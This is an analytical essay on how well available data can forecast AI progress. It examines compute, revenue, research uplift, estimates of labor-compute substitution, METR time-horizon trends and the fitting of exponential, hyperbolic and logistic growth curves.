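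| OpenAI's revenue | over $40 billion a year in August 2026 | about 3x in a year |

The chip series starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The estimates are based on manufacturers' specifications instead of measured performance, include chips that are not yet running, and do not subtract retired chips. When a company reports by fiscal quarter or half-year, Epoch AI spreads its sales evenly over the period. This smooths out the sudden changes that a statistician most needs to separate causes from trends. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

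Compute is harder to measure for a single company. Epoch AI inferred from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, Epoch AI could only give a range of 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

Compute has no single price either. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 and H200 in late 2025. The comparison uses what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for its chips. A laboratory inside Google therefore faces a different price from one that rents Nvidia chips.

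Companies count revenue differently, so it is less precise than it looks. Customers can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales, while OpenAI booked only 20% of it before 2026.

These figures give only a loose estimate of ε, the exponent that links effective compute to revenue in the minimal spending model, because customers switch between companies and keep finding new uses for existing systems. Suppose effective compute grows 13x a year, the starting rate in Kwa's model. If revenue triples, as OpenAI's did, ε is ln 3/ln 13, or 0.43. If it grows ninefold, as Anthropic's did in 2025, ε is 0.86. In the minimal model, a small change in the price trend changes compute growth by 1.7 times as much when ε is 0.43 and by 7 times as much when ε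 is 0.86.

The minimal model also assumes that spending is a fixed share of revenue. But the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Their spending depends heavily on what investors expect them to earn later.

### AI's effect on research speed

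There is no continuous data series for uplift, only scattered studies that used different methods and looked at different people. In a randomized trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In early 2026, technical workers surveyed by METR reported uplifts of 1.4x to 2x, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, find the upward trend clear but the magnitudes hard to interpret. They think 4x is very likely an overestimate. The randomized trial gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but the tools it tested are now long out of date.

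Tests of AI's research ability also give mixed results. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by AI and by human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

It is easier to observe how much researchers use AI. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, about the same pace. But a share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so we cannot infer from this growth how much research is now done by AI.

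Assessments of whole companies have produced different results. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought most of the speed-up came from AI's help with research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

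Both findings could be right, since the companies differ and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Laboratories have also been buying more compute while giving AI more of the work, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains faster progress.

### Why steady growth hides the exponents

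The same difficulty affects every exponent in the research equation. Software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β). That rate stays constant only if growth in labor and compute exactly offsets the rising difficulty of further improvements:

β·g_S = α·g_L + ζ·g_C,

where g_S, g_L and g_C are continuous growth rates. If labor doubles every year and compute grows 2.6x, g_L is 0.69 and g_C is 0.96. Many pairs of α and ζ then give the same growth in research input, L^α · C^ζ.

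| α | ζ | Past growth in research input | Effect of tenfold labor | Effect of tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 2.24x a year | 1.6x | 5.0x |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 2.24x a year | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.24x a year | 4.0x | 2.6x |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 2.24x a year | 6.3x | 1.8x |

All four rows fit the past equally well. If software efficiency grows 5x a year, β is also 0.5 in all four. But with compute fixed and research fully automated, progress would slow in the first two rows and accelerate in the last two, where α is greater than β.

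More years of data with the same growth rates would not help. Labor and compute grow at different rates, but each rate is constant, so every additional year gives the same equation. The equation also doesn't determine the overall size of the exponents, because it still holds if α, ζ and β are all doubled.

The growth rates are also uncertain. If software efficiency grows 3x a year instead of 5x, β is 0.73. If it grows 10x, β is 0.35, and α = 0.4 would be enough for acceleration. β also depends on the unit of compute. Using Epoch AI's figure for growth in the capacity to run AI agents, 4.6x a year, would raise β from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first row.

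To tell the rows apart, a researcher needs a period when one input departs from its trend. Suppose a company's compute grows fivefold in one year while its staff stays the same. By the end of that year, software efficiency would be growing about 7x a year if α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, but about 4x if α is 0.6 and ζ is 0.41. Even with such an unusually large change, these two growth rates would be hard to tell apart, because Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2x to 50x a year.

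### A regression on four companies

Companies' choices are another source of evidence. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used this reasoning in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and research compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

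A company that minimizes its costs under a CES production function follows the rule

ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where C is research compute, w is the wage and r is the rental price of an operation. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant, to allow for lasting differences between them. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 28% more compute per employee. Labor and compute would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop automated research.

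Then they changed one assumption. As training runs grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's latest training runs, which is research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term to the regression:

ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln(training compute).

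The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, labor and experiments are almost perfect complements, and extra AI researchers would achieve little without more compute.

The reversal comes from how the price of compute is defined. Suppose that an operation becomes half as expensive relative to wages while training runs become ten times larger. An experiment on the scale of a training run then costs five times as much relative to wages. If companies buy far more operations per employee, they appear to substitute compute for labor. But if experiments were as good a substitute for labor as operations appear to be, the higher price should have led companies to run over 60 times fewer experiments per employee.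 They did not make such a cut, so experiments and labor appear to be complements.

| Version | σ, compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (27 observations) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently (27) | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument (27) | 2.77 | 0.13 |

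Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first column's estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and close to the AI Futures Project's central value. The finding that compute and labor are substitutes therefore depends on the price data as well as the choice of equation. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version, but that is true only of the second column.

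The data have serious gaps. Headcounts include sales and operations staff. Financial statements cover wages at DeepMind until 2023 and at OpenAI until 2018, and job postings and salary websites fill in most of the rest. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

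The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is most harmful in the second regression. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could badly distort the result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. The regression therefore measures how headcount varies with relative wages. An estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company facing 10% higher relative wages had about 1% more staff. This is only indirect evidence about how companies substitute between experiments and researchers.

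Whitfill and Wu support the second equation by noting that adding training compute should not change σ if the first equation is correct. The argument would be stronger with independent data on research compute. The added variable is nearly the same as the regression's dependent variable, so any noise in the data would cause it to change the estimate even if the first equation were right. The study is good evidence that σ depends heavily on how research uses compute, but it gives little reason to prefer one value over another.

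### Returns to software research

Other researchers have tried to estimate how fast improvements get harder to find, usually by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science that suggests this ratio probably exceeds 1. It concludes that automated research could overcome diminishing returns and keep accelerating.

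Forethought's ratio measures research effort by the number of human researchers, so Forethought credits them with progress that came from more compute. In the earlier example, software efficiency grows 5x a year and labor doubles, which gives a ratio of 2.3 for every row of the table. With fixed compute, however, acceleration depends on α/β, which ranges from 0.4 in the first row to 1.6 in the last. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that α is greater than β. Forethought does treat limited compute as a major obstacle, but argues that more efficient algorithms could also reduce the compute that experiments need.

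Cunningham and colleagues include compute in research effort. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, on the theory that a cost-minimizing company spends more on the inputs that contribute more. Staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year, so research effort has too, whatever the weights. Software efficiency has also tripled every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. In the notation used here, this estimates (α + ζ)/β, the return to expanding labor and compute together, and can't be used to tell what AI labor would achieve alone.

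The return is also sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from 2024, but Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10x a year would raise the return from 1 to 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

### How much of research output comes from labor

Some studies avoid the problem of shared growth by comparing projects from the same period. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) examines computer vision systems published between 2012 and 2021. It compares systems from the same year, when researchers could draw on roughly the same published knowledge, to test whether teams with more compute or more skill got better results.

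Skill is hard to measure, so Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network condensed researchers' track records into a single number that predicted citations and journal quality. In the regressions on 136 vision systems, a 1% increase in compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% more progress, and a 1% increase in skill with 0.28–0.30% more. Their data were also consistent with σ = 1.

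This design removes the trend that all projects share, but other differences between teams remain. The best-equipped teams may also have had better data or more engineering support. Citations are an imperfect measure of skill, and team quality is different from team size. The results also come from image recognition work that predates the current generation of language models.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, took the opposite approach and fitted only one number for each measure of progress, a constant that sets the scale. Their "minimal economic model" is a Cobb-Douglas function of computing power and the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. They took the exponents from US industry accounts for scientific research, where staff receive about 80% of the value produced, so in the notation used here α is 0.8 and ζ is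 0.2.

Computing power doubled about every two years, but AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. The model explains this difference with an exponent of 0.2 on compute, which means that five doublings of compute double output once if labor stays constant. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents over several decades.

It does worse on capability. Scores on machine learning tests doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took a growing share of all computing, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. But at an exponent of 0.2, a sixfold rise in compute increases output only 1.4-fold. To match the test scores, the compute used for AI research would need to have doubled about every six months, as the compute in leading training runs did.

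The two studies imply that labor contributes much more than Kwa assumed. The table compares labor's share of the combined exponents, α/(α + ζ).

| Source | Basis | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Judgment | 0.12–0.35 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Vision systems compared within the same year | 0.56–0.71 |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Payroll in US scientific research | 0.8 |

The studies measure different outputs, and neither covers a current AI laboratory. A typical research organization spends little on computing, so payroll's share of its spending probably overstates labor's role in AI. If α and ζ add up to 0.9, a tenfold increase in labor raises output about 1.3-fold at the bottom of Kwa's range but 5.2-fold at a labor share of 0.8.

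### What better statistics can and cannot fix

A close fit can be weak evidence, because any two series that grow steadily will be highly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Given the right exponent, almost any steadily growing series would match the growth of patents about as closely as the minimal model does. The better evidence for the model is that an exponent taken from unrelated data gave roughly the right slope. But that is a single result, and other combinations of α and ζ would give the same slope.

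Simultaneity is a separate problem. Investment affects progress, but progress also attracts investment, so a regression estimate of one effect can include some of the other. The same problem arises within a company. If researchers become more productive, their wages may rise and each may use more compute. Whitfill and Wu would then see high wages together with heavy use of compute, even if wages had no effect on how much compute the company chose.

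They tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects wages but has no other connection to the choice between labor and compute. Both estimates stayed close to their original values. The instrument is imperfect because rapid AI growth may itself raise wages near the main laboratories. In the second regression, it is also a weak predictor of relative wages, falling just below a common statistical threshold. An instrument also cannot determine which of the two equations is right.

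If the wage figures contain random errors, a regression tends to underestimate how strongly companies respond to wages. Adding a control that follows the same trend as wages makes this bias worse, because the control absorbs much of the real variation and leaves the errors. This may partly explain why σ is near zero in the second regression.

Several tools can make such estimates more honest, but most of them cannot supply missing information.

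- **Priors.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with data. In the example with steady growth, the data would pin down the sum 0.69α + 0.96ζ but could hardly distinguish α = 0.2 from α = 0.6. The final estimate of α would mostly repeat the prior. Publishing both shows readers how much the data contributed.
- **Partial pooling.** The analyst estimates a separate value for each company but pulls it toward the group average, most strongly where data is scarce. This would stop DeepSeek's two years from producing an extreme estimate. It can't separate labor from compute if both grew together at every company.
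- **Profile likelihood.** The analyst fixes α at one value, refits everything else, records how well the model fits, and repeats this for other values. For the four rows above, the fit would be the same each time. A flat profile shows that the data cannot identify α, while a single best estimate would hide it.
- **Natural experiments.** An outside event sometimes changes one input for reasons unrelated to research. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in early 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If some laboratories lost planned compute as a result, researchers could compare their later progress with that of others. The comparison would fail if those laboratories simply rented chips elsewhere.
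- **Simpler models.** Douglas and Verstyuk argue that a few decades of annual data are a small sample, because each year closely resembles the last, so a model should have few free parameters. This reduces overfitting, but the parameters that the modeler fixes in advance can still be wrong.

The recent surge in AI labor may help more than any of these. If a laboratory's use of coding agents doubles every month while its staff and total compute grow much more slowly, the inputs no longer move together, and an analyst could look for a matching change in research output. Simultaneity would still be a problem, because laboratories use agents more when the agents get better, but the data would contain variation that earlier years lacked.

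### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into a rough test of whether AI progress now sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. With a return to research of 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration only if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15%.

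To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed no uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Opus 4.8, they used the 4x uplift reported by Anthropic's staff. This gives a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. An uplift of 2x would give only about 4% per point.

However, this conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. If software efficiency grows 10x a year and the return to research is therefore 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The recent gain per point could also be higher than the average. If half of the proportional gain in uplift came from the last four points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 19%. But uplift in people's work overstates the gain in research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain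 per point has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What laboratories could publish

Laboratories already hold much of the missing information. The table draws on the list that Cunningham and colleagues compiled.

| Quantity | Public evidence | What laboratories could add |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Estimates from 3x to 10x a year | Training compute of systems released since 2024 |
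| Research labor | Total staff, growing 2–3x a year | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Experiment compute | Its share of compute at a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | None | Spending by research area over time |
| Total research spending | Compute spending at several companies, without a time series | Annual totals and an index of input prices |
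| Effect of capability on research | Surveys, code counts and trials of older tools | Randomized trials that compare successive AI systems |
| Effect of capability on funding | Infrequent revenue figures | How better systems change the cost of raising money |

Outsiders can find it hard to separate even basic categories of a company's spending. When Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it could not isolate Anthropic's staff costs.

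The most direct way to estimate σ would be to give teams inside a laboratory randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognize that this would be expensive and suggest varying only the amount of AI labor. It would be cheaper still for a laboratory to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either input alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, σ is low. The answers would be opinions rather than measurements, but they would address how well labor and compute substitute for each other, which past growth rates cannot reveal.

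## Fitting different growth curves to the same capability data

Public data on labor, compute and software progress are too sparse and vary too little to determine the research equation. A forecaster can instead plot what AI systems could do at each date and extend the curve. This takes far less data, but the forecaster still has to choose a type of curve, and curves that fit the past similarly well can diverge enormously over the next few years. METR's record of time horizons is the best-known series of this kind.

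### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives people and AI systems the same self-contained software tasks and scores the results automatically. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times that skilled people took when they succeeded. The AI's own working time doesn't count. An AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

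ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − b · log₂(task length).

Here p is the chance of success, a reflects the system's ability, and b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Under the formula, each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%, and it would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

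The series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 would take people at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The original version covered 33 AI systems, 17 of them state of the art. METR re-estimated 14 systems on the new tasks and kept its old estimates for systems from before 2023. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the starting date.

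| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The longest of these doubling times implies growth of 3.6x a year, and the shortest implies 17x. The trend may be bending steadily upward, or it may have switched to a faster exponential around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, takes the second view. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training AI through trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

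*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements to include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is 10x growth a year, which is faster than the trend over the whole series but no faster than earlier estimates for the period since 2024.

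Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) notes that their intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, and that reasonable alternatives to its formula would lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes this wide interval to the model solving some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the January task set.

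ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) also allowed for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

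Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system could go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of any bend in the trend may therefore come from using task length as the scale.

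### Three curves and what they imply

Forecasters usually choose among three shapes for the horizon H at time t.

- **Exponential:** H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D). The horizon doubles every D months. It never levels off and never becomes infinite.
- **Hyperbolic:** H(t) = H₀/(1 − t/T)^k. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, 50% less if k = 1 and 10% less if k = 6.6. The horizon becomes infinite at time T, so the formula must fail before then.
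- **Logistic:** H(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀))). Growth is almost exponential at first. The curve reaches half of its limit, K, at the inflection point, t₀, and then flattens.

In an invented example, the horizon today is 4 hours and is doubling about every four months. The hyperbolic curve has k = 6.6 and T = 40 months, and the logistic curve has a limit of 200 hours.

| Curve | A year ago | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
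|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Hyperbolic | 0.7 hours | 4 hours | 42 hours | 1,700 hours | 15 million hours |
| Logistic | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 29 hours | 117 hours | 184 hours |

The curves differ by a factor of less than 1.5 both a year ago and a year from now, which is less than the usual error in one system's horizon. Three years from now, they give horizons of about one working year, more than 7,000 working years, and a little over one working month.

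An upward bend alone doesn't justify fitting a hyperbola, since faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. Even a real divergence in time horizon would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ord warns that time horizons could become infinite without other measures of intelligence doing the same.

### A plateau in the METR data

METR compared curves for 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It dismissed the logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already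 begun to level off.

To explain why recent progress had nevertheless looked exponential, they divided capability into two parts:

H = c₁ · B(t) · [1 + c₂ · R(t)].

B is the capability of the base system. R is the capability added by training the system to reason through a problem in steps before it answers, and it is zero for systems without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning system, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

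Ge and colleagues also prove that multiplying several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points gives exponential growth at first and a plateau after the last inflection point. In that simplified case, the percentage growth rate can only fall over time, because it falls for every curve in the product, so it can't produce the shortening doubling times in METR's data. The fitted version can reproduce them because the reasoning term takes effect partway through.

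The paper compares the curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the fitted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Free parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 3 | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 6 | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 6 | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but this comparison uses squared errors in minutes, so it mostly measures fit to the last few systems. An 18-minute error matters little for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, but it is several times the whole horizon of GPT-4. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally in 2019 and 2025.

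The worst result in the table is another reason for caution. The version with two exponentials becomes METR's curve when c₂ is zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well, yet its error is eight times larger. This is because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters. They aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

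Later measurements contradicted both plateaus. Leading systems had horizons of about 100 minutes in June 2025, so an inflection point in that month implies a limit of roughly 200 minutes. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, before the paper appeared. Two months later, its central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than double the Opus 4.5 figure.

The two-part model takes longer to test because it matches the exponential until July 2026. Extending METR's original trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 6 hours for that month. By then the base curve has mostly flattened and reasoning is halfway to its limit, so the total can roughly double at most, to about 13 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is about three times that maximum and nearly four times what the original exponential implies for November. Progress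 was therefore faster than even the forecast that Ge and colleagues had criticized as too fast. These ratios are approximate because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that change is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The model predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough, and a defender could say that one arrived in 2026. To make the model testable, its builders would have to define a breakthrough in advance.

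### The faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027

Other forecasters expected doubling times to shrink. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. It gave roughly 40% weight to a hyperbolic curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings would take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total.

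A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym criticized this choice in 2025. The date of the divergence does not depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would also pass every threshold within 45 months. For 2030, the formula returns a complex number. The 10% had no range around it, although lowering it to 5% would delay the divergence from 45 months to 90.

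The model then added a speed-up for AI's help with research, so even its "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. The critic ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it implied progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI assistance at only 3–30%.

The critic also found the arguments for the curve weak:

- **Release delays.** The builders argued that developers had begun to release systems sooner after training them. The critic replied that shorter delays make progress look faster than it really was, so correcting for them would weaken the case for acceleration.
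- **Skills for long tasks.** The builders thought that an AI needs fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one day to two. The critic doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.
- **Infinite horizons.** The argument that superhuman AI needs an infinite horizon overlooks that METR measures whether the AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. The horizon stays finite as long as the AI fails more often on longer tasks. The builders had made this point themselves.

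The critic fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 points to show how little the data constrain the forecast. Both curves grew faster than exponentially and fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The builders dropped the argument about release delays, agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent typical runs of the model, and paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They also accepted that their choice of hyperbola was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about the type of curve.

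They still expected growth to accelerate. They wanted to include every factor they considered highly relevant, even where data were lacking, and they found the critic's alternative curve less plausible than their own. They said that someone who ruled out built-in acceleration would find superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, but would still put the chance above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model.

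The critic was right that METR's data could not support this particular hyperbola, but the data also could not rule out acceleration, as the builders argued. The builders' defense therefore depends on their judgment about long tasks. The question still matters for the AI Futures Model, where a similar curvature parameter can move the forecast by two decades.

The disputed graph turned out to be roughly right about the pace. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that it showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, although GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes that August. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026.

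### Choosing between curves

A more flexible curve can follow the random errors in past data as well as the trend, and the errors won't repeat. Information criteria try to correct for this by charging for each parameter. For a small sample with normally distributed errors, a common version is

AICc = n · ln(MSE) + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1),

where n is the number of observations, MSE is the mean squared error, and k is the number of fitted parameters, including one for the size of the errors. Lower scores are better.

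Applying this criterion roughly to the results of Ge and colleagues gives 62 for the single logistic curve, 96 for METR's exponential and 110 for the model with logistic base and reasoning parts. The criterion correctly penalizes the two-part model, whose error would have had to be about a quarter of the exponential's to justify its extra parameters. But the single logistic curve scores best by a wide margin, even though its forecast was the first to fail. Counting parameters doesn't help if the errors are on the wrong scale, and the criterion cannot account for what happens after the last observation.

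AICc also treats the observations as independent. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses it to compare growth curves for humanoid robots and finds that the curve with the most parameters scores best by a wide margin. All twelve data points come from a single Morgan Stanley scenario, as the paper acknowledges, so the test mainly shows which curve best matches the bank's scenario.

METR's time horizons are real measurements, but they all depend on the same set of tasks, so fifteen of them contain less information than fifteen independent measurements would. When METR revised the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the whole trend steeper.

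A better test is to fit the curves to data up to some date and compare them with what came later. The curves in the next table all start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. In March 2025, METR's headline estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR also noted that it might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though this was based on only six systems. The hyperbolic curve takes its shape from the *AI 2027* model.

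| Curve | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 7 hours | 36 hours |
| Hyperbolic, first doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 7 hours | 58 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (5 to 66) | about 40 hours |

The later data are strong evidence against the seven-month exponential. They can't distinguish the four-month exponential from the hyperbola, because both are within a factor of 1.5 of a measurement whose error could easily be larger than that. With the same settings, the two curves would differ by a factor of about 20 a year later, so another year of measurements might show which fits better, if METR can keep writing tasks that are long enough.

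Held-out data can also improve the horizon estimates. Nguyen and Fithian fitted several versions of METR's formula to part of the task results and scored their predictions on the rest. A version that gives every AI system the same slope, b, beat METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. Predictions improved further when difficulty followed a flexible curve of task length that all systems shared. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each system, but this failed, probably because each curve had too little data. These tests don't use release dates, so they can't show which growth curve is right.

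A few recent observations can change the apparent shape of a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi describes this problem in another capability index. The scores of publicly released systems are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Zvi argues that only a lasting acceleration fits when Anthropic's internal systems are included.

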